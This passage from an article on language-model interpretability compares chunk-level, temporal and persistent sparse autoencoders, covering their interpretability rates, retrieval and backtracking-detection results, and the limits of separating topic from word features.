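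The language model processes the two chunks separately, so Cross-Chunk can't rely on traces of one in the other. It can do well only by keeping what the chunks have in common, such as their subject, and dropping their particular wording.

Wang and colleagues trained all versions on Qwen3.5-9B-Base, with 65,536 features and an average of 128 active at a time. They sampled 1,000 features from each dictionary and counted those with a stable meaning that no fixed phrase or punctuation pattern could account for. These made up 34.8% of the Mean-Chunk sample, about twice the 17.2% for BatchTopK, but about two-thirds of the Mean-Chunk sample still did not meet these criteria.

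Cross-Chunk did best at matching passages from the same document that shared few words. It ranked the correct passage among its top five candidates in 77.0% of cases, compared with 64.1% for Temporal SAEs. This task closely resembles Cross-Chunk's training objective, so the advantage is less surprising than its lead in sorting scientific papers from later years by field.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether "reasoning features" only track words such as "wait". They selected one feature per dictionary for backtracking, where a writer abandons one plan for another, then rewrote the passages to keep the change of plan but remove the telltale words. The Mean-Chunk feature still detected 66% of the rewritten passages, while the features from both token-level SAEs detected under 5%. Temporal SAEs had the highest detection rate on the original passages, which contained the words. The low figures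 apply only to the selected features. Other features in the same dictionaries might respond to backtracking without the words, and a search on the original passages could have missed them.

Two tokens with values 9 and 1 have the same average as two tokens with value 5, so even a perfect reconstruction of a chunk's average doesn't recover the individual token values. Mean-Chunk's reconstruction score of 93.8% refers to variation between chunk averages and therefore isn't comparable with the percentages for tokens. Cross-Chunk's score measures something else, because it is relative to a dense predictor of the neighbouring chunk.

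Averaging over chunks also uses context differently from the other methods. The average includes tokens after a word, so the code for "the bank of the river" can reflect "river" even though the activation at "bank" can't. Text before the chunk has no influence, because the model processes each chunk separately. If the code changes when the passage is about a loan instead of a river, an analyst can't tell whether the representation of "bank" changed or only the words around it, because the code describes the whole passage.

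### Topic, word and their interaction

| Method | Context it uses | What training rewards | Main measured benefit | Detail lost or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Feature Analysis | All earlier activations, through attention | Reconstruction from a predictable part and a sparse remainder | Slow structure such as events and speakers | Dense, mostly unlabelled context code and about a billion extra parameters |
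| Temporal SAE | Neighbouring tokens, in training only | Reconstruction and similar high-level features for neighbours | Topic features and more coherent steering | Less syntax as the emphasis on context grows |
| Persistent SAE | Each feature's own past | Reconstruction from decaying states | A signal that lasts hundreds of tokens | Hundreds of active states, with slow features harder to label |
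| Chunk-level SAE | All tokens in a chunk, none before it | Reconstruction of the chunk or prediction of its neighbour | Meaning that survives rewording | Position and contribution of single words |

The benefits in the table come mostly from separating what lasts in a text from what changes at each word. This separation is enough for an analyst if the network simply adds a topic component to a word component, as in the white fur example, but not if a later layer treats the word differently because of the topic.

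Suppose that the word "bank" adds 1 to one component of an activation and a river topic adds 1 to another. Two later units compute ReLU(word − topic) for money and ReLU(word + topic − 1) for the riverside. The word raises only the money unit by 1 when the river topic is absent, and only the riverside unit by 1 when it is present. A dictionary with separate features for the word and the topic reconstructs both activations perfectly, and the word feature is the same in both. The word's effect on the later units is completely different, but this can't be seen from the features or the reconstruction error.

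An analyst could look for such a change by applying Hoang and colleagues' removal test to the word feature, once after text about a river and once after text about a loan. The grid experiment with Temporal Feature Analysis is the closest to this test, because the words' relations came from the prompt and replacing a code changed the predictions. But the replacement succeeded for fewer than half of the words, and the experiment replaced the whole predictive code, so it can't show which feature's effect had changed.
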